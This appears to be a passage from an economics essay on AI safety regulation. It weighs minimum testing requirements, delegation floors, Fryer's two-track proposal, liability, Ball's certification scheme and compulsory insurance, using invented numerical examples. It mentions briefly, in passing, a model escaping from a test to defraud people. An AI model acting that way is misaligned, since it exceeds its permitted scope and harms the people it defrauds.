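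With more than two types, the developers that leave may be in the middle of the range. If a third developer has testing costs of 2 per unit and an outside option of 15, it leaves when the requirement exceeds 10.5 units. A requirement of 11 therefore drives it out, while the safe and risky developers both stay.

Even when the developer that leaves is the risky one, the benefit depends on what it does next. If it shelves its system, the system no longer endangers anyone. But if it releases the system abroad, it may do so without any testing, and people at home may still be able to use it over the internet.

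### Testing as an ordeal

In the earlier example, tests beyond the seventh unit prevented no harm. A minimum of just over 12 units would therefore make the safe developer spend about 5 on tests that only keep the risky one away.

Economists call a burden of this kind an ordeal. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) uses the term for pure losses that people must accept to qualify for a benefit, such as tedious paperwork. In the paper's example, a benefit is worth 100 to one applicant and 10 to another. If the ordeal imposes a loss of 11 on each, the first applicant still gains 89, but the second is deterred because they would lose 1.

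The ordeal sorts applicants who face the same cost but value the benefit differently. In the AI example, both developers value permission equally, and the requirement sorts them because their testing costs differ. In practice, developers could differ in both the value of permission and the cost of testing. If cutting corners made the risky developer's system more capable, permission might be worth 60 to it and only 36 to the safe developer. The risky developer would then stay with a requirement of up to 20 units, while the safe one would still leave above 16.

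Nichols and Zeckhauser conclude that restrictions must burden impostors substantially more than the intended recipients. In another of their examples, a government wants to help a low-wage worker but can see only earnings, so a high-wage worker could qualify by working less. Lowering the earnings limit from 4.375 to 3.6 makes this pretence less attractive, which lets the government raise the transfer from 1.25 to 1.575 without attracting the high-wage worker. The larger transfer more than makes up for the restriction, so the low-wage worker ends up better off. The total gain is small, at about a tenth of what the transfer achieved without the restriction. A safe developer gets no such compensation if the minimum rises while the reward stays fixed.

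*Screening Frontiers* (2026) considers a government that can combine ordeals with taxes, and finds that an ordeal is worth adding only if it sorts people in the right direction and makes the tax more effective at screening them. If an AI regulator already charged an entry fee or made developers liable for damage, extra testing would probably have to make the fee or the liability more effective at screening developers.

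Theory alone may not even show which group a uniform requirement would deter more. Hanna, Alatas and colleagues (2012), in *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, point out that time spent applying for aid costs the rich more money but may cause the poor more hardship, so a longer application could deter either group.

### Sorting by size

Some testing costs do not depend on risk. A developer may need a testing team, secure computers and lawyers before it runs any tests, and these cost a small company about as much as a large one.

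Suppose this fixed cost is 30, on top of the usual 1 or 3 per unit, and all outside options are zero. Permission is worth 36 to a small developer and 100 to a large one, which has more customers.

| Developer | Value of permission | Leaves if the requirement is above |
|---|---|---|
| Small and risky | 36 | 2 |
| Small and safe | 36 | 6 |
| Large and risky | 100 | 23.3 |
| Large and safe | 100 | 70 |

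Any requirement between 6 and 23 units keeps both large developers and drives out both small ones. This separates developers by size, which helps only if the large ones happen to be safer. To drive out the large risky developer, the regulator would have to require almost four times as much testing as it takes to drive out the small safe one.

The regulator could reduce this problem by paying the fixed cost itself, for instance by running a public testing facility.

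### Keeping good sellers in the market

The early departure of safe developers resembles a problem that *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates with cars. If buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, they pay a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars then keep them, which lowers the average and drives out more sellers.

Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, examined whether a minimum quality standard could help, and found that it increases welfare in a number of cases, although it is not generally the best possible solution. The blog Healthcare Economist sets out the model for doctors. Their quality, q, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the income they give up by practising, R(q), rises with quality. The price, p, depends on average quality and on the number of doctors. Without a standard, doctors up to some quality q* practise, where

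R(q*) = p(q*/2, q*).

With a minimum quality L, the condition becomes

R(q*) = p((q* + L)/2, q* − L).

The standard raises average quality and reduces supply. Both effects raise the price, which can attract better doctors.

The first effect can be powerful, as an invented example shows. Suppose R(q) = q and patients pay one and a half times the average quality, however many doctors there are. Without a standard, the price is 0.75q*, which is less than the q* that the best remaining doctor could earn elsewhere. That doctor leaves, the price falls, and this repeats until nobody practises. With a minimum of L, the price is 0.75(q* + L), and every doctor between L and 3L stays. A minimum of 0.2 keeps doctors with qualities from 0.2 to 0.6 in the market, and a minimum of one third keeps everyone above that level. Any higher minimum only removes doctors whose services are worth more to patients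 than they cost.

The same effect could reverse the order in which AI developers leave. Suppose the safe developer's outside option is 28, and permission is worth 45 instead of 36 because customers will pay more when they know that only safe systems remain. A requirement of 16 units then costs the risky developer 48, more than permission is worth, so it leaves. The safe developer keeps 29 and stays. This works only if customers care about safety and understand what the rule achieves. They may not care enough if most of the harm would fall on other people.

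Leland's result also relies on the government knowing every seller's quality, as Berk and van Binsbergen (2017) note in *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*. An AI regulator that knew every system's risk would not need to infer it from which developers stay. In practice, a regulator can enforce a minimum amount of testing, which is closer to requiring doctors to spend a certain number of years in medical school. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, finds that minimum standards for activities such as education may or may not benefit society, even when the activity helps to reveal who has innate ability.

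Metzger also finds that if better sellers have worse alternatives instead of better ones, several of Leland's conclusions fail, including that some licensing is always desirable. Leland's argument is therefore most relevant to AI if safe developers have the better outside options, as in case B.

In *Minimum Quality Standards and Asymmetric Information*, Chambers and Weiss (1990) raise a more fundamental objection. They consider growers of oranges whose quality neither buyers nor the government can verify, and suppose that better oranges cost more to grow. Because low-quality growers can produce large quantities more cheaply, any scheme that gets growers to report their quality honestly must have them produce at least as much as high-quality growers. A standard that reduced the worst growers' output to zero would therefore reduce everyone's output to zero. Chambers and Weiss conclude that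 a minimum quality standard is never part of the best feasible policy, unless that policy is to sell no oranges. Their reasoning doesn't apply directly to the two-developer example, where the risky developer has the higher costs. It would matter more if safe systems were more expensive to build and the regulator could not check the results.

Berk and van Binsbergen worry instead that customers may lose even if the standard removes the right sellers. They model a profession that includes charlatans, who sell a service they cannot deliver. The risk of hiring one already lowers the price. When a standard drives charlatans out, the price rises by as much as the expected service improves, and then rises further because fewer sellers compete. Customers are worse off and the remaining sellers gain. Unlike in Leland's model, the higher price cannot attract more skilled sellers, because everyone with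 the skill is already in the profession.

That assumption may be reasonable for advanced AI in the short run, since few companies can build the most capable systems. But Berk and van Binsbergen count only the interests of buyers and sellers. Much of the case for safety testing concerns harm to other people, and the price doesn't include a discount for that harm. Their argument is a bigger problem for the claim that a minimum reduces rents, because a minimum that removes competitors can increase the survivors' profits. Leland similarly found that an industry that sets its own standards is likely to set them too high. Support from established AI developers for a demanding minimum is therefore weak evidence that the level is right.

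### Testing more than the minimum

Developers can also reveal their risk without leaving, if those with riskier systems choose to test more. Liability can give them a reason to do so.

In the earlier example, a defect would do $1 billion of damage, each round of testing costs $15 million, and the efficient level is one round for the safe developer and three for the risky one. If developers must pay half of any damage, the first three rounds save the risky developer $40 million, $20 million and $10 million, so it chooses two. The first round saves the safe developer only $10 million, so it chooses none. Each wants one round fewer than the regulator would like, but the risky developer still wants more than the safe one.

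A minimum of one round separates the two developers, because the safe developer does one round, which is efficient, and the risky developer does two. If the regulator raises the minimum to two rounds, which is the common efficient level, both developers do two and the regulator can no longer tell them apart. The higher minimum also wastes $5 million on the safe developer's second round and doesn't improve the risky developer's testing.

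Economists call such problems delegation problems. A principal that cannot pay an informed agent for its information decides which actions to permit, and the agent picks one. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, credit Holmström (1977) with first defining the problem. They apply it to trade agreements, in which governments promise not to exceed a tariff ceiling but may charge less. A government under strong pressure from a domestic industry charges the maximum, while one under weaker pressure chooses a lower tariff and so reveals something about its situation. In AI testing the bias runs the other way, because developers want to do too little, so the rule that corresponds to a tariff ceiling is a minimum testing requirement.

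### How high is the best floor?

Suppose each developer needs some amount of testing, θ, which is what the regulator would require if it knew the developer's risk. Needs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 units, and riskier developers need more. Each developer prefers to do 2 units less than it needs, or none if it needs less than 2. The regulator's loss is the square of the difference between the testing a developer needs and the amount it does. A developer's loss is the square of the difference between θ − 2 and the amount it does. There are no payments, and no developer can leave.

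With a floor of f, every developer that needs less than f + 2 does exactly f units. The others do θ − 2, which costs the regulator 2² = 4 each. For floors up to 8, the average loss is

[(f³ + 8)/3 + 4(8 − f)] / 10.

It is smallest when f² = 4, so the best floor is 2.

| Floor | Share of developers doing exactly the minimum | Regulator's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 3.47 |
| 1 | 30% | 3.10 |
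| 2 | 40% | 2.93 |
| 5 | 70% | 5.63 |
| 8 | 100% | 17.33 |

At the best floor, developers that need less than 4 units of testing all do 2, so the regulator cannot distinguish between them. Half of these, the safest fifth of all developers, do more testing than they need. The other half do too little, though more than they would have chosen without the floor. The regulator can infer how much testing each of the remaining 60% needs from how much it does. For example, a developer that does 5 units must need 7.

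The common efficient level in this example is 5 units, the average need. A floor at that level is worse than no floor, and a higher one is worse still. A floor of 5 is better than making everyone do exactly 5 units, which would result in a loss of 8.33, because the floor allows the riskiest developers to do more.

The best floor rises as developers become more reluctant to test, up to a limit. If each developer wants to do b units less testing than it needs, the best floor is b as long as b is at most 5. If b is above 5, the best rule is to require 5 units from everyone and ignore what developers know. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the mirror-image result for an expert who wants to do too much and therefore needs a ceiling.

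So the best floor in this setting never exceeds the common efficient level, however reluctant the developers are. This follows from Amador and Bagwell's condition that the action must be efficient on average for the types that the limit binds. Here, the floor must equal the average need of the developers doing the minimum. These are the safest developers, so their average need cannot exceed that of all developers. The regulator in this example cares only about the amount of testing, not rents. A floor above the common efficient level makes both the testing and the separation worse, so it would have to be justified by its effect on rents.

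### Would another kind of rule do better?

A regulator could also leave a gap in the high levels of testing it permits, such as between 4 and 6 units in the example. Half of the developers that would have chosen a level in this gap would move up to 6, and half would move down to 4. The regulator's average loss from these developers would rise from 4 to 4.33, because those that moved down would do far too little testing. The gap would help only if riskier developers made up more than about 58% of this group.

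Amador and Bagwell's general conditions reflect this. They note that when the agent's bias does not depend directly on its private information, a floor is the best rule if preferences meet some further conditions and higher types are no more common than lower ones, which includes an even spread of types. If most developers were very risky, a simple floor might not be best.

A regulator may not know how common each type is. *Random Cap* (2026) studies a principal in this position who wants to guard against the worst case, with quadratic losses and a constant bias as in the example. For this principal, a random ceiling, announced before the agent chooses, does better than any fixed ceiling. By symmetry, a random floor should likewise do better than a fixed one, but a regulator would find it hard to justify to developers a lottery that gave their competitors a lower minimum.

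The regulator has to keep to whatever rule it chooses, even after developers' choices reveal how much they need. When it sees a developer do 5 units, it can infer a need of 7 and will be tempted to order 2 more. If developers expect this, one that needs 7 units will do only 3 at first. The regulator will then infer a need of 5 and order the developer to do 5, which is what the developer wanted. Once developers behave like this, the regulator's inferences about their needs are wrong.

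Giving developers a choice can also increase their gain. In the example, their average loss is 12.3 if everyone must do exactly 5 units, but 2.1 with a floor of 2. The regulator does better with the floor too. However, *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) shows that when the two sides disagree enough, letting the informed party communicate what it knows can help the decision-maker and harm the informed party.

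The example also assumes that a floor has no effect on developers that already exceed it. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) finds that when firms compete on quality and price, a standard that forces low-quality sellers to improve leads high-quality sellers to improve too, to avoid closer price competition. The regulator might therefore get more testing than the example suggests, even from developers already above the floor.

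### When developers can choose and also leave

If developers can leave the market, that is usually a reason to set a lower floor. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) finds that the best price cap for a monopolist is higher when the firm may close than when it must stay in business, because a tighter cap would drive out firms with high costs.

*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) describes a similar problem, in which a regulator chooses a minimum output. The least productive firms shut down, the middle ones produce exactly the minimum, and the most productive produce more. A firm on the verge of shutting down earns no profit, so it loses nothing by closing, but its customers lose whatever they gained from its products. The regulator has to count that loss against raising the minimum.

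If AI testing follows this pattern, the safest developers are the ones that leave. The firms that leave are those that would have chosen the least output, and in the delegation example the safest developers would choose the least testing. Suppose a developer leaves if its loss is greater than 9. A floor of 2 units then drives out every developer that needs less than 1 unit, which is the safest tenth. A floor of 1 keeps everyone and still provides about two thirds of the improvement that a floor of 2 would bring if nobody could leave.

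The two routes to separation thus rely on opposite assumptions. Exit removes the risky developer when an extra unit of testing costs it more than it costs the safe one. Choices above the floor reveal risky developers when they gain more from an extra unit than safe ones do. In the second case, raising the floor hurts the safest developers most, and they leave first unless their outside options are worse. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) extends the delegation problem to agents whose outside options differ by type, for example because of fixed costs. A more realistic model of AI testing would probably need to allow for such differences.

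### What if riskier developers do not want more testing?

Amador and Bagwell assume that the agent's preferred action rises with its type. For AI, this means riskier developers would choose to test more. Whether they do depends on how much of the damage they have to pay for. In the example with a $1 billion defect, if developers pay a tenth of the damage, the first round of testing costs the risky developer $15 million and saves it only $8 million, so neither developer tests voluntarily. The same happens if developers pay half of the damage and each round costs the risky developer $45 million instead of $15 million.

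If no developer wants to test at all, every developer does exactly the minimum, so the regulator learns nothing about their individual needs. In the example with needs between 0 and 10, the best minimum is then 5, the efficient level when everyone does the same amount of testing, and the regulator's average loss is 8.33.

It is also possible that safer developers want to test more. Tests might cost them less, and they might expect good results that they can show to customers. Suppose a developer that needs θ units of testing would choose to do 8 − θ, or none if θ is greater than 8. Without a floor, the safest developer does 8 units that it doesn't need, while the riskiest does none. The average loss is 33.3.

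The best uniform minimum is now 6 units, which is above the common efficient level. Developers that need more than 2 units all do the minimum, and their average need is 6. The safest fifth do between 6 and 8 units, which reveals that they are safe. This is the closest the delegation example comes to supporting the claim.

The average loss at this floor is 11.7, much of it from unnecessary tests by the safest developers. If the regulator can also forbid extra testing, it can reduce the loss to 8.33 by requiring exactly 5 units from everyone. The regulator wants riskier developers to test more, but under any rule that gives developers a choice, the riskier ones test no more than the safer ones. Chambers and Weiss find the same conflict among orange growers. When efficient output rises with quality across all growers worth keeping, honest reporting is possible only if assigned output stays level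 or falls as quality rises. If the growers produce anything at all, the best feasible policy is therefore to assign them all the same quantity.

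## Would a choice of regulatory tracks do better than a single requirement?

A regulator can also offer developers a choice of rules and learn from what they choose. Fryer, an economist at Harvard, argued for this in March 2026, on the grounds that regulators learn nothing from uniform AI rules because safe and risky developers comply with them in the same way. That is true only if every developer stays in the scheme and does exactly the minimum.

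Fryer also thinks that badly designed rules drive out useful systems, and reports working with companies that stopped using hiring algorithms because of the legal risk, even though the algorithms had chosen candidates more on merit than people did.

Fryer would instead offer two tracks. A developer on the first has light duties but gives an auditor full access. A developer on the second faces strict liability, which means it pays for any harm its system causes, however careful it was. The hope is that only a developer with little to hide will choose the first track.

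### Who would choose which track?

The two developers' systems have a 4% and a 16% chance of containing a $1 billion defect. Each round of testing costs $15 million and halves that chance. Suppose the audited track requires one round and protects the developer from liability, and giving the auditor full access costs the developer $10 million in staff time and computing. The liability track requires no testing, and both developers can afford to pay for any damage. These details are invented, and Fryer's tracks could differ.

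On the liability track, the safe developer runs one round and expects to pay $20 million in damages, for a total cost of $35 million. The risky developer runs three rounds and also expects to pay $20 million in damages, for a total of $65 million. Both amounts of testing are efficient. The audited track costs either developer only $25 million, so both choose it if the audit has no consequences. The risky developer then saves $40 million and skips two rounds that it should have run.

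The audit therefore has to cost a risky developer more than $40 million on average. If the auditor recognises a risky system half of the time, the penalty must exceed $80 million. At a quarter of the time, the penalty must exceed $160 million, which is more than the $100 million that release is worth. The track must also cost the safe developer less than $35 million, so paperwork and mistaken penalties can add at most $10 million.

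If both conditions hold, each developer's choice of track reveals whether it is safe or risky. The auditor then visits only safe developers, but the regulator has to keep paying for audits that never find anything, because risky developers would switch tracks if they expected fewer audits.

The audited track may also add nothing if liability works this well. The safe developer runs one round on either track, so the audit prevents no harm. It shifts $20 million of expected damage from the developer to the victims and uses up $10 million plus the auditor's wages. The regulator could instead apply strict liability to everyone.

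The best argument for the audited track is probably that lawsuits are expensive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) cites estimates that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases (lawsuits over harm) reaches the victims. At that rate, lawyers and administration would absorb $10 million of the safe developer's expected $20 million, and the audited track would break even before counting the auditor's wages.

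### Tracks that differ only in testing and payment

Without audits or liability, a menu faces a more basic obstacle. Return to the model in which a unit of testing costs the safe developer 1 and the risky developer 3, in millions of dollars. Suppose each track consists of an amount of testing, t, and a payment, T. The incentive constraints are

T_S − t_S ≥ T_R − t_R and T_R − 3t_R ≥ T_S − 3t_S.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves t_S ≥ t_R. So whatever the regulator pays, it cannot get the risky developer, whose testing cost is higher, to test more than the safe one. Any payment that persuades the risky developer to do extra units is more than enough to attract the safe developer.

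This matters because riskier systems usually need more testing. Suppose the benefit of one more unit is 5 − t for the safe developer and 9 − t for the risky one, which keeps the average at 7 − t. With λ at 0.3, the efficient levels solve

5 − t = 1.3 and 9 − t = 3.9,

which gives 3.7 units for the safe developer and 5.1 for the risky one.

If neither developer has an outside option, the regulator might try paying 3.7 for 3.7 units on the safe track and 15.3 for 5.1 units on the risky track, which would cover each developer's costs. The safe developer would then choose the risky track and keep 10.2 after costs. If the regulator adds 10.2 to the payment on the safe track, the risky developer moves there and keeps 2.8. Adding 2.8 to the payment on the risky track draws the safe developer back to it. No pair of payments for these quantities leads both developers to choose the tracks meant for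 them.

Economists call this conflict non-responsiveness. Guesnerie and Laffont (1984) proved the general condition behind it in *A Complete Solution to a Class of Principal-Agent Problems*. If types differ steadily in how they trade off the action against money, any pattern of actions a principal can induce through payments must move in one direction as the type changes. They also gave an example in which no incentive scheme can extract information the principal can use.

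In the two-developer example, the regulator does best by treating both developers alike. The requirement is then 4.1 units in case A, where neither developer has an alternative, and 4.7 in case B, where the safe developer's outside option is worth 20. These figures are the same as before, but they are now the best among all menus of testing and payment that keep both developers in the scheme. In case B, a uniform requirement above the common efficient level of 4.4 therefore beats every other such menu. This is the strongest theoretical support for the rent-reducing half of the claim, although the regulator still cannot tell the two developers apart.

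Being unable to tailor the tests costs little here. Even a regulator that knew each developer's type would gain only $245,000 per developer by requiring 3.7 units of testing from one type and 5.1 from the other, instead of 4.4 from both.

Whether a choice of tracks does better depends on how much the two developers' systems differ in danger. In cases A and B, a single requirement is best if a unit of testing prevents at least 3.2 more harm when the risky developer does it than when the safe one does. Below that, a menu of tracks does better. Suppose the benefit is 7 − t for both developers. In case A, the regulator should then offer 10.7 for 5.7 units of testing, which the safe developer takes, and 7.5 for 2.5 units, which the risky developer takes. Compared with a single requirement of 4.1 units, this menu reduces the safe developer's rent from 8.2 to 5 and improves the regulator's objective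 by $1.28 million per developer. But the risky developer does less than half as much testing as the safe one, which few safety regulators would accept.

### What an audit or a penalty changes

Audits remove the obstacle by exposing developers that lie about their costs to a penalty. In the menu that covers each developer's costs, only the safe developer wants to switch, and it gains 10.2 by overstating its testing costs. Suppose the regulator audits one in five of the developers that report high costs, and audits always reveal true costs. A penalty of 51 for lying then cancels the expected gain, and the regulator can require 3.7 and 5.1 units without paying any rent.

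That outcome is worth $1.52 million more per developer than the best single requirement in case A. Half of the developers report high costs, and the regulator audits a fifth of those, so the scheme is worthwhile as long as each audit costs less than $15.2 million. If developers can pay no more than 30, the regulator has to audit at least 34% of those reporting high costs, and the limit falls to about $8.9 million per audit.

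Liability works differently because its cost to a developer depends on how dangerous the system is. On Fryer's second track, the risky developer runs three rounds of testing without being required to, while a safe developer on the same track would run one. The regulator doesn't need to know which developer is risky. A tax equal to the expected harm could have the same effect if the regulator and the developers agreed about the risk.

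### Developers that cannot pay

All of this assumes that developers can pay what they owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when people who cause harm can't pay for it. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses only $30,000, and so takes only as much care as if the harm were $30,000. In the paper's larger example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on making it safe.

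Limited assets can stop Fryer's tracks from separating safe developers from risky ones. Suppose an audit catches a risky developer half the time and the penalty is $100 million. The audited track then costs the safe developer $25 million and the risky one $75 million. The cost of the liability track depends on the developer's assets. For simplicity, the table ignores the effect of testing costs on those assets. The last column adds up testing, access and expected harm, but leaves out legal costs and the auditor's wages.

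| Each developer's assets ($ million) | Safe developer's cost under liability | Risky developer's cost under liability | Who chooses liability | Average cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35 (one round) | 65 (three rounds) | Risky only | 55 |
| 700 | 28 (no testing) | 58 (two rounds) | Risky only | 57.5 |
| 250 | 10 (no testing) | 35 (one round) | Both | 67.5 |

With assets of $250 million, both developers prefer liability because they would not have to pay for most of the damage. Their choice therefore does not reveal which one is risky. The safe developer does no testing, and the risky one does a single round.

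A uniform minimum of two rounds would cost society $55 million per developer, whatever the developers' assets. This is less than the two tracks would cost when assets are limited, and the same when developers can pay in full. The tie depends on the invented $10 million cost of access. If access cost $5 million, the tracks would cost $2.5 million less per developer than the uniform minimum in the first row, not counting the auditor's wages.

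Shavell also found that limited assets weaken a negligence rule less than they weaken strict liability. A developer that takes proper care owes nothing under a negligence rule, so the last round of testing needed to meet that standard removes its liability entirely, rather than just lowering the chance that it has to pay. In the example, strict liability produces efficient testing only if developers have at least $750 million, while a negligence rule would need only $375 million. But after an accident, a court would have to work out how many rounds of testing that system had needed, which the regulator didn't know beforehand.

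A regulator can also combine liability with a minimum standard. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) considers a regulator that cannot observe each party's risk and so sets one standard for all. Without liability, the best standard is the most efficient single level of care for all parties. If liability makes the riskiest parties take more care than that, the best standard is lower, because it spares the safest parties some unnecessary care while liability still makes the riskiest take more. If parties have too few assets for liability to have this effect, the best standard is the same as without liability, and adding liability achieves nothing. The best standard is never higher with liability than without it, but the model ignores information rents.

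Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether victims are likely to sue, and the administrative costs. AI developers know their systems best, which favours liability. But when the possible harm is very large, the developer may be unable to pay for it, which favours regulation. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of a system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to care whether the toll might be even higher. The essay proposes punitive damages, which exceed the victim's compensation. These would affect such a company only if they applied to smaller incidents that it could survive.

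### How much can two options achieve?

A two-track scheme is crude because developers come in more than two types, but research on government purchasing suggests that crude menus can still work well. As in Laffont and Tirole's model, the buyer wants a single item from a supplier with hidden costs and hidden effort. The buyer lets the supplier choose between a fixed price, which lets it keep any savings, and reimbursement of whatever it spends. Oxera's *Menu regulation* (2018) describes how low-cost companies take the fixed price and keep some rent, while high-cost companies take the reimbursement, make less effort and earn no rent.

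Rogerson (2003), in *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation*, compared this menu with the best possible contract, which would offer a different deal to every type. According to Chu and Sappington, in *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts*, Rogerson found that the menu captures at least three quarters of the best contract's gain over reimbursing everyone, assuming all costs within a range are equally likely. Chu and Sappington dropped that assumption and found that the menu can perform much worse if high costs are common and the range is wide. They also tried replacing the fixed price with a lump sum plus a set fraction of the supplier's costs.

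| Share of suppliers with costs in the upper half of the range | Gain captured by fixed price or reimbursement | Gain captured by cost sharing or reimbursement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 89% |
| 75% | 50% | 84% |
| 94% | 19% | 80% |

The fixed price fails in the last row because it has to be high enough to attract suppliers with fairly high costs, which gives the few low-cost suppliers large rents. Cost sharing avoids much of this and captures more than 73% of the gain for every distribution that Chu and Sappington analysed. A regulator that knows little about developers' costs should therefore be careful about which two options it offers. The original pair may still be worth using, because it minimises the worst-case expected payment when the buyer doesn't know the supplier's preferences (Garrett, 2014, *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*).

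These results would apply fairly directly to a regulator that subsidised testing and could offer a fixed grant or reimbursement. They are of little use for assessing Fryer's tracks. A purchaser wants the same item from every supplier, so the conflict between efficiency and incentives that leads to pooling doesn't arise. The three-quarters figure measures money saved, and there is no reason to expect two tracks to capture a similar share of the gain from matching tests to risks.

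Offering a choice can do harm. *Simple contracts* (2022) studies agents whose type and effort are both hidden. For a given effort, a risk-neutral agent picks the contract that pays it the most, which is also the one that costs the principal the most. Removing options can therefore help the principal, and under certain conditions a single contract is best. The two developers with $250 million in assets illustrate the danger, since both use the liability track to avoid the audit.

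### Certification in return for protection

Ball proposes a scheme that resembles Fryer's but relies on private auditors. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could opt in to certification by one of them, with annual audits. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its systems. It would lose this immunity if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body revoked it for breaking the standards. The commission could withdraw the licence of a body that ignored violations.

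Ball defends the protection on the grounds that AI will be a platform technology like electricity or the telephone, and nobody sues the phone company when a fraudster makes a call. Ball accepts that a developer should probably be liable if its own model escapes from a test and defrauds people, so the protection presumably would not cover the Medicare breach. If developers' knowledge is mainly about how their models behave without misuse, offering the protection will do little to get them to disclose it.

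Who opts in also depends on what the certificate measures. Suppose all the harm in the example comes from misuse, developers can pay for that harm, and the audit costs them nothing. If certification requires two rounds of testing, it costs $30 million. The safe developer would otherwise face $35 million under liability and the risky one $65 million, so both opt in, and the scheme has the same effect as a uniform minimum of two rounds. If certification requires three rounds, it costs $45 million and only the risky developer wants it. The certificate would then separate the two types, but customers who took it as a sign of safety would mistake the risky developer for the safer one.

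A standard for results would work better. If a certified system may have at most a 2% chance of a defect, the safe developer needs one round of testing and the risky one needs three. Both opt in and test efficiently. But the certifier must be able to measure the remaining risk, so this solves the regulator's information problem only if the certifier doesn't have the same problem.

Limited assets are a problem here too, because protection from liability is worth little to a developer that could not pay damages anyway. If each developer had $250 million in assets, the safe developer would stay out of a scheme that required two rounds of testing, and no developer would join one that required three.

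Ball's proposal is one of several similar ones, including Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2026). Hadfield and Clark worry about relying on industry for technical standards because they think democratically accountable bodies should make the value judgements involved. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises the certifiers' incentives. In most of these proposals, the developer selects and pays its certifier, so a strict certifier may lose business. Developers therefore also choose from a menu of certifiers, which the regulator didn't design. If certifiers differ in strictness, the developers with most to hide have the strongest reason to pick the most lenient.

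AI Frontiers reports that a California bill offering a liability shield failed in 2026, while Connecticut has created a pilot in which certification would help companies in court without fully shielding them.

### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money if the assessment is wrong. Developers with limited assets are unlikely to buy enough cover voluntarily. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium on a $100,000 policy would pay for losses that a person with $30,000 would never have to bear, and someone indifferent to risk would buy no cover.

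If the law required developers to insure the full $1 billion, the effect would depend on what insurers could see. An insurer that could see both the testing and the underlying risk would charge each developer its expected harm. The safe developer would then run one round of testing and the risky one three, however little money they had. If insurers could see only the testing, they would charge either developer $50 million after one round, $25 million after two and $12.5 million after three. Both would choose two rounds, the common efficient level. If insurers could see neither the testing nor the risk, no developer would gain from testing, and the average premium would be $100 million, as much as release is worth.

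Insurers might learn a developer's risk by offering a choice of deductibles, the part of any loss that the developer pays itself. After two rounds of testing, the safe developer has a 1% chance of causing the damage and the risky one 4%. Suppose full cover costs $40 million, the risky developer's expected harm, and an insurer also offers a policy with a $250 million deductible for $30 million. Switching to the second policy would save either developer $10 million in premiums. The risky developer would expect to pay $10 million towards the deductible, so it gains nothing by switching. The safe developer would expect to pay only $2.5 million, so it switches.

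The safe developer still pays $32.5 million in expectation for a system that does $10 million of expected harm, compared with $25 million under a single policy for everyone. A $750 million deductible would reduce its cost to $17.5 million, but only a developer with that much money could accept it. A competing insurer could also undercut the second policy slightly and still make a profit, and both developers would then move to the cheaper policy.

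That is a possible argument for the single specialised insurer that Trout (2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*) recommends for the largest developers. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, would ideally make the insurer a mutual, owned by the companies it insures, so that it could return excess premiums to them. The insurance mandate would cover only catastrophic risks and forbid pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm if insurers' efforts to monitor and price risk outweigh the weaker incentive insured companies have to be careful, and that this is unlikely to happen in AI without a mandate. Even with one, losses from the largest disasters would exceed the coverage of any plausible policy, as Noema points out.

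A requirement to insure is also a uniform minimum, but it sets a level of financial coverage instead of a level of testing. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such requirements tend to improve care if insurers can observe it and to weaken care if they cannot. They may also shut out parties with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. In the case where insurers can observe nothing, a $100 million premium would leave the safe developer with no profit from a system whose release is worth $65 million more than its testing and remaining harm. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) finds that when care reduces the size of an accident instead of its probability, it can be best to ban everyone who could not pay for the damage. Such a ban would sort AI developers by wealth, whether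 or not the wealthy ones were safer.

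## What changes if developers do not know their own risk?

The developers in the examples so far have known how risky their systems are, but real developers may know little more than the regulator. OpenAI, for instance, apparently did not know about the Medicare breach for most of the first eight weeks. Two developers with equally dangerous systems can therefore estimate their own risk differently.

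Suppose each of two systems has a 10% chance of containing the $1 billion defect, but nobody knows this figure. One developer believes the chance is 4%, and the other believes it is 16%. As before, each round of testing costs $15 million and halves the chance. The first three rounds prevent $50 million, $25 million and $12.5 million of expected harm, so two rounds are efficient for both developers. If both must pay for all the damage they cause, the first developer runs one round and the second runs three, because each relies on its own estimate. Testing and remaining expected harm then cost society an average of $61.25 million per developer, compared with $55 million if both run two rounds.

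Any scheme that separates these two developers sorts them by confidence. If the regulator took confidence as a sign of safety, it would give lighter duties to the developer that underestimates its risk.

### A trial before release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a regulator that faces this kind of disagreement. The model has two periods and one developer, which has already designed its system. In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or beta test it on a limited number of users. The test may produce public information about how much harm the system does. In the second period, the developer either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it, and a withdrawn system does no further harm.

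The harm falls on the whole population and grows with the number of users. The developer charges users the highest price they will accept and suffers no more of the harm than a single household does, and possibly none.

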